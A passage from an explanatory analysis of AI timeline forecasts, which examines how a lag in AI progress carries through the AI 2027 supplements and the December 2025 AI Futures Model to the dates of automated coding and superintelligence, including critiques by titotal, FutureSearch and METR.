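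How much of a delay carries over also depends on its cause. In 2025, compute was mostly on schedule while capability fell behind. If that continues, companies will have more chips at each level of capability than OpenBrain had, and they should recover part of the lost time. If the chips themselves had been three months late, companies would not have accumulated extra chips in the meantime. The path of h would have shifted three months later along with capability, and the full delay would have carried over.

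How far progress depends on the calendar rather than on AI capability is disputed. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that growth in the compute available for experiments probably helped drive the acceleration in 2026. If so, some of that speedup would have come even with less capable models, and time lost in 2025 is partly recoverable. But AI itself would then have contributed less to the acceleration, so progress would speed up less as AI improves. That would push back the later dates for a reason separate from the 2025 delay.

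In some of the AI Futures Project's simulations, the intelligence explosion fizzles out before reaching superintelligence, and the date of superintelligence then depends largely on when enough chips exist. Losing a few months on software in 2025 would hardly matter in those simulations, provided that software caught up before enough chips existed, but losing a few months on chip production would matter a great deal.

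Tadepalli also points to a possible bottleneck after SAR. People who expect slower progress often argue that an AI that is superhuman at AI research will still need data from other fields before it can match top experts everywhere. An early lag carries over in full if companies can only start collecting that data once they have an SAR, but it shrinks if they collect the data while they wait for one.

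### Do small delays compound?

The commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* who stretched 21 months to 26 didn't think the extra five months made a drastic difference. But they worried that if acceleration depends on reaching certain capabilities at certain times, such as AI that can help with research, "even small delays might compound or cause us to miss windows entirely." They doubted that this would matter much in practice, because the scenario has little AI-driven speedup before the 1.5 multiplier of early 2026.

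Compounding and missing a window are separate problems. A capability threshold does not make a one-off delay compound, even if research speeds up greatly once AI crosses it. The threshold is part of f(C), so AI that reaches it three months late gets the same boost and stays three months late. The commenter was therefore right not to worry much, though the argument doesn't need the small speedup in 2025.

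The gap in capability on any given date does compound. In the example with k = 0.5, a path that starts three months late is at first about three months' worth of progress behind, measured at 2025 speed. By month 21 it is almost 17 months' worth behind, because the path that started on time is moving much faster by then. The widening gap could be decisive for a company racing a rival, but the late path still reaches each level, including superintelligence, exactly three months after the other.

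Delays add up when they recur. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) simulates a 60-day wait before each new model joins the research. In the simulation, these waits delay ASI by 126 days, about twice the length of a single wait.

A window works differently because it closes on a set date. Suppose that outside inputs hold steady for 24 months and then fall to half their strength, just as the on-time path in the example reaches its runaway. The late path still has three months of work left, which takes six months at half speed, so the lag doubles. If the inputs fell to a tenth of their strength, the lag would grow to 30 months. The late path would miss the window altogether only if progress stopped almost completely.

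A funding collapse or a government ban on large training runs could do that. But since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has assumed in its forecasts that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Its dates therefore leave out the chance that a few months' delay gives governments time to stop or slow development.

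## How did the April 2025 models treat early progress?

The April 2025 supplements contain three models. Two estimate when the superhuman coder (SC) arrives, and the third estimates how long superintelligence takes after that. None has an input for being behind schedule, so a forecaster has to decide which number a lag should change. In the simplest model, the resulting delay can be a few weeks or eight months, depending on that choice.

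### Extending the time horizon

In the simplest model, which Lifland and Jurkovic call time-horizon extension, an AI becomes a superhuman coder (SC) once it can finish long enough coding tasks 80% of the time. The starting point is Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 80% time horizon was 15 minutes. Lifland's central estimate for the horizon an SC would need was 10 years, and Jurkovic's was a month and a half. Both estimates are in working time, with 2,000 hours to a year.

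Lifland thought six months would be enough if the tasks were real work and the best people had set the times. He raised the target to 10 years because METR's test tasks lack some difficulties of real projects, such as poor feedback, and because the people who set METR's times were competent but not the best. His 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years.

Going from a time horizon of 15 minutes to Lifland's target of 10 working years takes about 16 doublings, and reaching Jurkovic's target of a month and a half takes about 10. Both put the current doubling time at 4.5 months, between METR's figures of seven months for 2019 to 2025 and three and a half months since 2024. If the doubling time never changed, Lifland's target would be 73 months away and Jurkovic's 45.

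Lifland gave that steady growth a probability of 45%. He gave another 45% to a superexponential curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and the last 10% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% more. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. Both then added the four months for an AI to become fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one month because companies have better models in-house than they have released.

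### What a lag costs on the superexponential curve

If T is the length of the first doubling on the superexponential curve and d is the ratio of each doubling to the one before, the first n doublings take

T × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

months. As n grows without limit, dⁿ shrinks to nothing and the total approaches T/(1 − d). With T = 4.5 and d = 0.9, that is 45 months. All the remaining doublings together, however many there are, take ten times as long as the current one.

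The current time horizon doesn't appear in T/(1 − d). If AI could handle only 7.5-minute tasks at the start instead of 15-minute ones, and T and d stayed the same, the horizon would still become infinite after 45 months. The AI would need one more doubling, but the series of ever shorter doublings is endless, so the total time would be the same. But if the first doubling took 5.5 months instead of 4.5, every later doubling would be proportionally longer and the total would rise to 55 months.

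Lifland and Jurkovic's simulation stops at a finite target, which changes both results. The table shows the formula applied to their central estimates, before accounting for any help from AI or the smaller adjustments.

| | Infinite horizon | 10 working years (Lifland) | 1.5 working months (Jurkovic) | 10 working years, steady doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months needed at central estimates | 45 | 37 | 29 | 73 |
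| Extra months if the starting horizon is half as long | 0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| Extra months if the first doubling takes a month longer | 10 | 8.2 | 6.5 | 16.3 |

With a finite target, a lower starting level delays arrival, because the extra doubling at the end takes time. That doubling takes longer when the target is nearer, but at Lifland's target it adds only three and a half weeks. A longer doubling time causes somewhat less delay than it would with an infinite target, because the series stops early, but the delay is still at least six months.

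The superexponential curve is less sensitive than steady growth to both kinds of lag. With steady doubling, halving the starting level delays the result by 4.5 months, and lengthening each doubling by a month adds 16 months, one for each doubling left. But the superexponential curve is very sensitive to d, the percentage by which each doubling is shorter than the last. If d were 8% instead of 10%, the infinite horizon would come after 56 months instead of 45. The April 2025 simulation used exactly 10% in every superexponential run. Lifland added some uncertainty about d in May.

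### titotal's objection to the starting point

The physicist titotal objected in June 2025 that a forecast should depend on how capable AI already is. If the starting horizon were 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, AI would need 36 more doublings to reach Lifland's 10-year target, but with the same T and d it would get there only eight months later.

In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the forecasters agreed that this result would be absurd but blamed it on how the input was changed. They think doubling time depends on how capable AI is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the starting doubling time. This shifts the whole curve later, but once AI reaches a 15-minute horizon, the next doubling still takes 4.5 months. Extending the 10% rule back to 15 nanoseconds makes the first doubling take 16 years and puts a 15-minute horizon about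 160 years away.

The same correction makes a large difference for a more realistic lag. Suppose AI has a time horizon of 7.5 minutes when the forecasters expected 15. On the shifted curve, the doubling from 7.5 to 15 minutes takes five months (4.5 divided by 0.9), so every later horizon arrives five months late, a pass-through of 1. Changing only the starting level in the code gives a delay of zero to seven weeks for the same shortfall.

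The forecasters' version represents a lag better because it makes the speed of progress depend on capability, and so treats the shortfall as a one-off delay. But a low score could also be a sign that progress will stay slower, with longer doublings at every capability level.

One early result shows how hard it is to tell these apart. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, with an 80% horizon of 26 minutes, about 0.8 doublings above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. The forecasters calculated a doubling time of about seven months counting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release in late February, and about four months counting from 1 April, when their simulations start. They seem to have counted the second interval as 3.2 months instead of 4.2, so the second estimate should be about 5.3 months.

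With each of these as the length of the first doubling, the infinite horizon is 69 or 53 months away. The 16-month difference comes from one test result and the choice of starting date. A careful forecaster would not reset the trend because of one model, and Lifland and Jurkovic's range for the doubling time was 2.5 to 9 months. An early lag on this curve matters mostly for what it implies about the doubling time, and a few months of data are weak evidence about that.

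### Does the horizon really accelerate?

titotal also thought that the superexponential curve deserved much less weight. METR had tested only a handful of models, and many different curves fit them. In one comparison, titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable numbers, about equally well to the same data. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other had reached only a few months by then.

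The forecasters liked that demonstration but drew the opposite conclusion about the weight, and now think 45% was too low. They argue that an AI much better than people at every task would succeed at tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite, which steady doubling would never reach. Lifland adds that short tasks each call for their own specialized knowledge, while long tasks rely on the same few skills, such as planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes. He argues that an AI with those skills for a one-year project therefore has most of what it needs for a two-year project.

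METR (2026) considers the argument from infinite horizons a good one. The AI Futures Project's later model uses the same kind of curve, but METR warns that the project's forecasts are highly sensitive to exactly how fast the growth accelerates, and that there is little data on that.

Lifland also expects the acceleration to become substantial only once tasks take weeks or months, and he concedes that the 10% rule is too aggressive at short horizons. If he is right, AI in 2025 was still on a nearly steady part of the curve, where being one doubling behind means a delay of a full doubling time. Measurements from that period would also be of little use for estimating how sharply the curve bends later. His May 2025 revision moved the model partway toward this view. Only a quarter of the runs accelerate from the start, and the chance that acceleration has begun rises as the horizon grows. That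 change delayed the median SC date by five months.

### The help that AI gives before full automation

The months in the table are months of progress at the 2024 pace. Lifland and Jurkovic converted them into calendar time by assuming that AI increasingly speeds up algorithmic research until the SC arrives. Lifland's central progress multiplier rises from about 1.1 at the start to 8.5 at the SC, and Jurkovic's rises to 5.5. The multiplier applies only to the algorithmic half of progress, so overall progress at the SC in Lifland's model is about 4.75 times as fast as in 2024.

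This acceleration applies even in the runs with "steady" doubling, so their horizons also grow faster than exponentially in calendar time, as titotal pointed out. The forecasters have since added a note saying so.

At Lifland's central values, a month of progress at the 2024 pace takes an average of about 0.65 calendar months. The ten months of progress that a slower doubling time adds before the horizon becomes infinite therefore take about six and a half calendar months.

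The conversion also shrinks some lags that it probably shouldn't. The multiplier depends on how much of the distance to the SC has been covered since the simulation began. If AI starts three months further back, the same rise from 1.1 to 8.5 is spread over a longer distance, and the SC arrives only about two months later. The delay should be nearly three months, because the extra work comes at the beginning, when AI helps very little. A multiplier that depended on AI's capabilities instead would preserve almost the whole lag.

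titotal found a more serious fault by running the model backwards from 2025. In earlier years the multiplier fell below 1, which would mean that AI had slowed research down compared with having no AI at all. The cause was a bug. Lifland had meant the part of the multiplier above 1 to grow exponentially, from 0.1 to 7.5, but the code applied exponential growth to the whole multiplier. Halfway to the SC, AI was speeding up algorithmic research 3.06 times instead of the intended 1.87. This is the bug that made the median date nine months too early.

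Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, partly in response to another critic, Peter Johnson. The largest change was a better treatment of diminishing returns, under which each doubling of total research effort brings the same amount of progress, and it alone delayed the median SC date by 13 months. The May revision and the bug fix together moved the median in the time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the chance of an SC by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

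Those 27 months came almost entirely from corrections to the model and not from news about AI. By comparison, the lag that Lifland and Kokotajlo later measured for the end of 2025 was about three months. The forecasters called such revisions normal for a young field, and said that the alternative to a flawed model is intuition alone. titotal's view was that nobody should base life decisions on a model with so little support. Whoever is right about that, an error of 27 months in the model makes it a poor tool for working out what a three-month lag does. (The model that replaced it in December 2025 puts full coding automation about three to five years later still than the April one, according to the AI Futures Project, in large part because it assumes less help from AI before that point.)

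### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland gave more weight to the other superhuman coder model, benchmarks and gaps. It starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering problems from METR, and adds up the time needed to get from a top score to an AI that can do the real job. Lifland and Jurkovic defined a top score as 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human could reach in eight hours per problem. The best AI score at the time was about 0.6.

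The forecasters fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores and projected a top score some time in 2026. titotal noticed that the simulation never used this curve. It used date ranges the forecasters had chosen themselves, September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. They replied that the curve had informed those ranges, but largely agreed that the RE-Bench step served little purpose, which they attributed to a lack of time. A slow year on RE-Bench would therefore have changed the superhuman-coder date only if a forecaster had decided to move the range. Lifland and Jurkovic made one such adjustment before publication, because METR had reported no new record in the first quarter of 2025.

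After RE-Bench, AI has to cross seven gaps in sequence. The table gives the median estimates in months of progress at the 2024 pace. The last column combines the views of two professional forecasters from FutureSearch.

| What AI still has to learn | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks, up to about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work without ready-made tests and clear instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
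| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills particular to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Speed and low cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

If AI reaches the top RE-Bench score three months late and the gaps stay the same size, the SC comes three months late too. The exception is a run in which the SC arrives after 2028. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that the human part of research progress slows by half from about 2028 and compute growth by half from 2029, because companies can't keep raising their spending and hiring at the same rate. Work that slips past those dates takes longer, so a three-month lag can grow to as much as six. (*AI 2027*'s critics disliked this assumption as well: *Comments on AI 2027* calls it implausible that progress would go on growing exponentially at half the rate.)

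A delay in crossing one of the gaps has a much larger effect, because Lifland and Jurkovic drew the gap sizes with a correlation of 0.7. They thought that if one skill proves hard, the others probably will too.

In simulated runs where large codebases take six months of progress instead of Lifland's three, the median for working without ready-made feedback rises from 6 months to about 10, and the median for speed and cost rises from about 7 to about 12. The medians for the five gaps that follow large codebases add up to about 35 months instead of 21.5. A three-month overrun thus goes with nearly 14 further months of work, though AI's help would shorten both in calendar time. The lag grows because the overrun is evidence that the remaining work is harder too, even though it does not cause the later delays.

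This large effect depends on Lifland's wide ranges. He thought the codebase gap might take anywhere from two weeks to a year and a half to cross, so he could learn a lot from the first result. A disappointing score in 2025 doesn't necessarily have the same effect, because missing a target on a coding test is different from taking twice as long to cross a gap.

*Comments on AI 2027* objects that forecasts like this have failed before, because people are bad at listing what a job requires and keep finding new gaps once AI has crossed the old ones. A reply to the post accepts the warning but argues that with earlier benchmarks, it was clearer from the start that a top score would be nowhere near enough. If the objection is right, early milestones that arrive on time are weak evidence that the superhuman coder will also arrive on time.

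### FutureSearch's later dates

FutureSearch used the same list of gaps and got a median of 2032, four years later than Lifland's result from this model and five years later than Jurkovic's. The difference comes mostly from the gaps that METR's tests cover least, not from the time horizon, for which FutureSearch's estimate was the shortest of the three.

FutureSearch thought that an AI might need to understand a million lines of code to make the right changes to a codebase, and that companies might struggle to generate training data of that complexity. It also cited AI agents' reliance on feedback in RE-Bench, where they checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with about three times for human experts. Much of the agents' success came from adjusting the initial settings and checking again, which doesn't work when there is no score to check. Goals in a real company are also vague,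 and they shift as dozens of people change their minds about what they want.

In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, FutureSearch adds that even on a well-defined project, a team of agents must work out a lot, such as who does which part and how to combine the results. It set its overall median at 2033, about a year later than its model's, mainly because governments might intervene, leading companies might stumble, and those companies might not prioritize building a superhuman coder.

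If FutureSearch was right about the gaps, a lag of a few months in the time horizon would be a small part of the uncertainty. Longer tasks make up only 17% of its total, compared with 42% of Lifland's. On its estimates, even if time horizons had grown exactly on schedule in 2025, most of the work would still have been ahead, on skills that had no good test yet.

### From the superhuman coder to superintelligence

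The takeoff model by Kokotajlo and Lifland also starts from human research time, which it shortens with the progress multiplier.

For the step from the SC to the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), they considered several possibilities:

- The first SC might already be an SAR (15%).
- It might lack some skills that engineers could train with no more compute than the SC had needed, which would take people about two years (25%).
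- Training those skills might need more compute, and better algorithms would have to make up for it, which would take about five years (30%).
- The obstacle might be a scientific problem, such as learning from much less data, which would also take about five years (30%).

Their median of four years summarizes the cases other than the first.

For the next step, from the SAR to the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), they used a rule about diminishing returns. They estimated that about 10 years' worth of research, at the 2025 pace, would have accumulated by the time AI matched the median researcher at the company. If people needed five more years to get from there to an SAR, the stock of research would have grown by half. The SIAR is twice as far above the SAR as the SAR is above the median researcher, so the stock has to grow by half twice more, from 15 years to about 34. The difference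 is the 19 years of human work.

The multipliers are partly survey results and partly guesses. For the SAR, one method gave 417, which Kokotajlo and Lifland thought too high, and two others gave 26 and 24. The estimate of 26 starts from researchers who work 30 times as fast. They would have only a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of their own time, and informal polls suggested that this would cut their progress per hour to about 22%, for a speedup of 7. Having 30 times as many researchers, all as good as the best one, would raise the speedup further, though by less because they would be near-copies of one another.

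The multipliers depend on the milestone, not the year, so a delay in reaching the superhuman coder delays superintelligence by almost exactly the same amount, as in the earlier example of a three-month delay. Kokotajlo and Lifland did not test this against other start dates.

The arrival date of the superhuman coder (SC) does affect the later steps in two ways. First, a later SC would have more than 10 years of earlier research behind it. If it had 11, and the gap from median researcher to superhuman AI researcher (SAR) were still five years, the step to the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) would need about 18 years of human work instead of 19, which saves about five days at takeoff speed. Second, a later start would come with more chips. This would matter more, but Kokotajlo and Lifland listed growth in compute among the things they had no time to model.

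In this model, a late SAR after an on-time SC is a strong reason to expect a slower takeoff, while a late SC alone is not. If going from median researcher to SAR takes 10 years of human work instead of five, the stock doubles, and it has to double twice more to reach the SIAR. That takes 60 years of human work instead of 19. At the central multipliers, the step from SAR to SIAR then lasts about 11 months instead of just under four.

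FutureSearch also expected a slower takeoff. Its median time from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher was 0.55 years, compared with 0.3 for Kokotajlo and Lifland. Its median time from superhuman AI researcher to superintelligent AI researcher was 1 year, compared with their 0.3, even though it estimated that humans alone would need 11.5 years for this step and they estimated 19. The slower pace must therefore come mainly from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research.

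That disagreement shows a weakness in keeping the two supplements separate. If the superhuman coder arrives late because AI helps researchers less than Lifland and Kokotajlo expected, the same shortfall should also lengthen takeoff. But the takeoff model uses only the superhuman coder's arrival date as input, not the reason for that date.

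## How does the AI Futures Model carry a delay forward?

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 replaced the separate coding and takeoff forecasts with one set of equations covering the present day to superintelligence. If software is harder to improve or chips are scarcer than the forecasters thought, changing the same parameter both delays the Automated Coder (AC) and slows the takeoff after it. A forecaster still has to decide which parameter to change to reflect a lag, and how much of the lag carries forward to later dates depends heavily on that choice.

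### The equations

The model measures capability as effective compute, E:

E = C × S

C is the compute used to train the best model, and S is software efficiency, which starts at 1 today. An AI with ten times today's effective compute is as capable as one trained with today's methods on ten times as much compute. A company can reach that level with more chips, better algorithms or both.

Companies improve their software by running experiments. The rate at which they complete them, X, depends on experiment compute K and coding labor L:

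X = [a × (K^0.65)^r + (1 − a) × (L^0.5)^r]^(1/r)

The exponents 0.65 and 0.5 give chips and coders diminishing returns. Ten times as many chips count as about 4.5 times as many, and a hundred times as many coders count as coding ten times as fast. The weight a sets the relative importance of chips and coding. The parameter r, about −0.15 in the central case, makes them complements, so a shortage of either limits X. Because r is negative, even unlimited coding labor can raise X only up to a ceiling that depends on the chips. The height of that ceiling is unknown, and the forecasters' 90% interval for research speed with unlimited coding labor runs from 2 to 201 times the normal speed.

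The AI Futures Model counts both people and AIs as coding labor. It divides coding into many tasks, and the share AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. People move to the remaining tasks. Extra work on one task hardly makes up for missing work on another, so the last tasks AI can't do slow down coding as a whole.

The remaining equation gives the speed at which software improves:

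dS/dt = S^(1−β) × T × X

T is research taste, which multiplies the value of each experiment, and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find. Dividing both sides by S gives software's percentage growth rate, T × X / S^β. At Lifland's central value of about 0.3 for β, a company that has doubled its software efficiency needs about 24% more research effort (T × X) to keep improving it at the same percentage rate.

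Better software raises E, which lets AI do more of the coding and improves its taste. Both speed up the next round of software improvement. The other inputs come from outside this loop. The forecasters enter compute and human staff numbers as schedules over calendar time, and they assign fixed shares of the compute to training, experiments and running AI coders.

### Where each stage speeds up the next

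The first stage ends when AI can do all of a company's coding. This automated coder (AC) greatly increases L, which raises X towards the ceiling. An AC changes little by itself if the ceiling is only twice the normal speed, but the next stage could be very short if the ceiling is a hundred times the normal speed.

In the second stage, which ends with the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), AI takes over choosing experiments. The model calls skill at this "taste" and sets it at 1 for the median human researcher and 3.7 for one at the 99.9th percentile. AI replaces the researchers it surpasses, and the company's taste is the average over the remaining humans and the AIs that replaced the others. This average rises slowly while AI is replacing only the weakest researchers, then quickly once everyone relies on the AI's judgment. Taste multiplies X from outside the brackets, so the ceiling on coding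 doesn't limit its effect.

Coding matters less and less in the third stage, from SAR to superintelligence, because chips have become the bottleneck. What matters most is whether taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. Suppose that taste grows as the m-th power of effective compute and that compute stays fixed. Software's percentage growth rate is then proportional to S^(m−β), so progress accelerates if m is greater than β and decelerates if it is smaller. The equations also give the ratio, b, of each doubling time of research speed to the one before:

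b = 2^(β/m − 1)

With Lifland's central values in December 2025, 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m, b is 1.2, and each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. The April 2025 takeoff model had implied a b of about 0.7. If the first doubling takes four months, five doublings take about 11 months with a b of 0.7 and about 30 months with a b of 1.2. (In the full model takeoff is faster than this, because compute keeps growing and AI gets somewhat better at coding too.)

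The central case is close to the boundary, and 38% of Lifland's simulations fell on the accelerating side of it. According to the AI Futures Project, in August 2026, after seeing an unpublished evaluation of research taste by P-Zero Research, he raised his estimate of how fast AI's taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3 and his estimate of the top researcher's taste from 3.7 to 4. Together these changes raise m by about a sixth. Applied to the December values, with everything else the same, they would lower b from 1.2 to about 1.07 and shorten the five doublings from 30 months to 23. Two modest revisions would therefore shorten takeoff by seven months, though neither concerns how far AI lagged behind the scenario in 2025.

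### What a late start does to takeoff

Suppose AI needs somewhat more capability than the forecasters assumed to do all of a company's coding, so the AC arrives three months late. The forecasters specify the AC's research taste directly, so the late AC has the same taste as one that arrived on time. If compute grows 2.6-fold a year, it also has about 27% more compute. But takeoff then runs further into the years when the forecasters expect compute and staff to grow more slowly.

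A test by Brendan Halstead, who helped build the model, shows which effect is larger. After the launch, a reader noticed that one of the time-horizon settings also changed the length of takeoff. The step from AC to superintelligence took 2.7 years when each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the last, and more than four years when the doubling time stayed constant. This was odd, because the model uses time horizons only to work out how much effective compute an AC needs. Halstead suspected that takeoff was longer simply because it started later, so he tested this by delaying the AC in several ways.

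| Change to the settings | AC | Superintelligence | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes only 1% less time than the last | January 2040 | March 2044 | 50 months |
| Current doubling time of 9.5 months | December 2039 | February 2044 | 50 months |
| Highest horizon requirement, and each doubling takes 5% less time | July 2038 | August 2042 | 49 months |
| The same, with a current doubling time of 6 months | August 2040 | November 2044 | 51 months |

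Runs in which the AC arrives at about the same time have takeoffs of about the same length, whatever caused the delay. Between the earliest and latest of these runs, the AC moves by 25 months and superintelligence by 27, a pass-through of about 1.1. The longer comparison gives a similar pass-through of just under 1.2, if the 2.7-year takeoff began around 2031, roughly when coding is automated under Lifland's central settings. In that case, about nine years of delay lengthened takeoff by a year and a half.

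By this measure, a three-month delay to the AC would delay superintelligence by about three and a half months. For an AC in 2027 or 2028, the extra delay could be smaller, since the forecasters don't expect the main slowdown in compute until around 2029. Halstead added that the settings he changed can also affect takeoff by making automation more gradual. He thought this mattered less than compute but hadn't checked.

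One reader disputed that slower growth in compute should bend the trend, arguing that a straight line in calendar time would be the better forecast until shortly before the AC. The reader added that a similar model of semiconductors made in 1990 would have predicted badly. Someone replied by asking why a moderate fall in investment wouldn't bend the trend if a massive fall would break it. If the reader is right, slower compute growth would add little to the delay of a late takeoff, and the pass-through would be closer to 1.

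### When the cause of the lag affects takeoff too

Halstead changed only the settings that determine when the AC arrives. The cause of a lag could also affect the later stages, in which case the model gives a larger delay.

| Explanation of the lag | Effect on the AC | Effect on takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation of coding needs more capability | Later | Slightly longer |
| Compute or staff grow more slowly | Later | Longer |
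| Software gets harder to improve more quickly (higher β) | Later | Much longer |
| AI's research taste improves more slowly | Little change | Much longer |

In the model, slower growth in compute affects training runs, experiments and the number of AI coders a company can run. Slower hiring affects coding labor, so it matters little once AI does the coding. A chip shortage is therefore a more lasting problem than slow hiring.

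The simulations reflect these shared causes. Lifland and his colleagues drew correlated values for coding and taste, and some other parameters, such as β, affect progress both before and after the AC. Research speeds up at least as sharply as in the April 2025 takeoff model in 17% of all Lifland's runs, but in 35% of those where the superhuman coder arrives in 2027. In this model, a late superhuman coder is therefore evidence for a slower takeoff, even though the delay itself does little to slow the takeoff.

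The model could also overstate a delay because it assigns the AC a fixed level of taste, so postponing the AC also postpones AI's progress in taste. If AI falls behind only in coding, a late AC should have better taste than an early one, and the second stage should be shorter. A forecaster who thinks the lag is confined to coding has to raise the AC's taste by hand.

### Which observations set which date

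Before August 2026, the AC date depended on how long the current doubling of the time horizon takes, whether later doublings get shorter, and what horizon an AC needs. The forecasters disagreed widely about the required horizon. In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought three years of working time would be enough, while Lifland's estimate was about 125 years, which would take more than five further doublings to reach.

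The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* shortened the current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, mainly because of new data from METR. Kokotajlo also cut his coding requirement from three years to one, which alone saves six or seven months at a steady doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. That saving came from a change of judgment about what coding demands, and it is about twice the three-month lag measured for the end of 2025.

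Whether the doublings get shorter has an even larger effect. In Kokotajlo's December 2025 settings, a constant doubling time moved the AC from 2029 to 2034, or only to 2030 if the doubling time was four months, about the rate since 2024. Kokotajlo suspected that the fast growth since 2024 was temporary. AI companies had been rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from attempts at tasks, and they can't keep up that pace once it takes up most of their training compute.

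Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, criticizes the model mainly for this sensitivity. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026), he points out that this one parameter can move the AC from 2028 to 2049. Kwa doubts that anyone can determine it precisely, because it isn't clear what a time horizon of several years means. A longer project involves more details and more contact with other people, and an AI with a three-year horizon might need as much guidance from a manager as a person would, or much less. He thinks even rough estimates of uplift would narrow the range more.

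A parameter that can move the answer by 21 years is a serious problem for anyone using the model to carry forward a delay of a few months.

The length of takeoff depends on other factors, and is most sensitive to how much AI's research taste improves with each doubling of effective compute. It also depends on how good the AC's taste is, how far the best human researchers are ahead of the median one, how much research slows when a company has a tenth of the experiment compute, and how high the ceiling on coding is. Evidence on these factors is thin. For example, a survey with 12 responses supports the assumption about how taste varies among researchers. Kwa thought that the model undervalues the very best researchers because it counts them only as a small part of an average, even though they set the direction for everyone else. Kokotajlo didn't expect much new evidence on takeoff speed during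 2026, and thought that disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than the parameter values.

### Extrapolating coding uplift

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added coding uplift and revenue as two more ways to estimate the capability an AC needs. Each forecaster now weights the three methods and combines the results.

For uplift, a short calculation comes close to the full model. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the calculation subtracts 1 and assumes that the remainder doubles at regular intervals. With U for today's uplift, A for the uplift at the AC and D for the doubling time, the wait is

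D × log₂[(A − 1) / (U − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at the AC. The uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. The table shows the results for other values.

| Current uplift | Doubling time | Uplift at the AC | Wait | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 months | May 2028 |
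| 1.5 | 5 months | 20 | 26 months | October 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 months | April 2030 |

Starting from 1.5 instead of 2 halves the remainder, so AI needs one more doubling and the AC comes five months later. A longer doubling time has a much larger effect, because each month added to it delays the AC by about 4.2 months. Under this rule, a lower current level therefore adds a fixed delay, while slower growth lengthens the whole wait proportionally.

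The last two rows use the average from Anthropic's April 2026 staff survey and the bottom of METR's range, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound. Their AC dates are two and a half years apart. The uplift of 32 in the fourth row is the full model's median. The forecasters lowered it for the simple rule because AI can do coding work less efficiently than people, a factor the full model leaves out.

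The 3.5-month doubling time is based on uplift estimates from Anthropic. In September 2025, the median estimate among 30 of the company's heaviest users of its coding tool was 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Seven months later, the average estimate with Claude Mythos Preview was 4. Uplift minus 1 had therefore risen twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling every two months. But Mythos Preview was well ahead of Anthropic's long-run trend in capability, so the forecasters instead used the date at which a model on the trend would have been as capable, and got 3.5 months.

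Anthropic's staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them. Kokotajlo argued that this hardly affects the doubling time as long as the bias hasn't grown much. For example, if people always report twice the true remainder, the growth rate is still correct. A bigger weakness in the estimate is that the two surveys may not be comparable, since one used the median of a group chosen for heavy use and the other used a geometric mean. Kokotajlo settled on 5 months partly because Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher whose judgment he respects, had the sense that uplift was growing more slowly.

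A reader of the August update raised a more basic objection, that even a large speedup doesn't show that AI can work without human coders. The reader suggested looking for evidence of independent work instead. An uplift of 20 could mean that AI does 95% of the work and people are still essential for the rest. The full model assumes that AI will take over the last tasks at some level of capability. Its S-shaped curve for the share of coding that AI can do levels off above 100%, at 105% by default. If the curve leveled off at exactly 100%, people would always do some important task better, which the forecasters consider unrealistic. As the curve passes 100%, uplift also grows faster than the simple rule implies.

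### Revenue, and how far the three methods agree

The revenue method extrapolates the leading AI developer's annualized revenue to the level the forecasters associate with an AC. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and in August the index was rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters expected slower growth soon and used revenue growth of five- to sevenfold a year. Because the model links revenue to capability rather than to time, slower data center construction also lowers the revenue forecast.

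In all three methods, an AI that is behind by a factor of two is four or five months late, provided that growth continues at the expected rate. If the remainder of uplift is half what a forecaster expected, the AC comes five months later at Kokotajlo's doubling time. If revenue is half the expected level, catching up takes a little over four and a half months at sixfold annual growth. If the time horizon is half the expected length, the delay is 4 to 4.5 months at the doubling time from April 2026.

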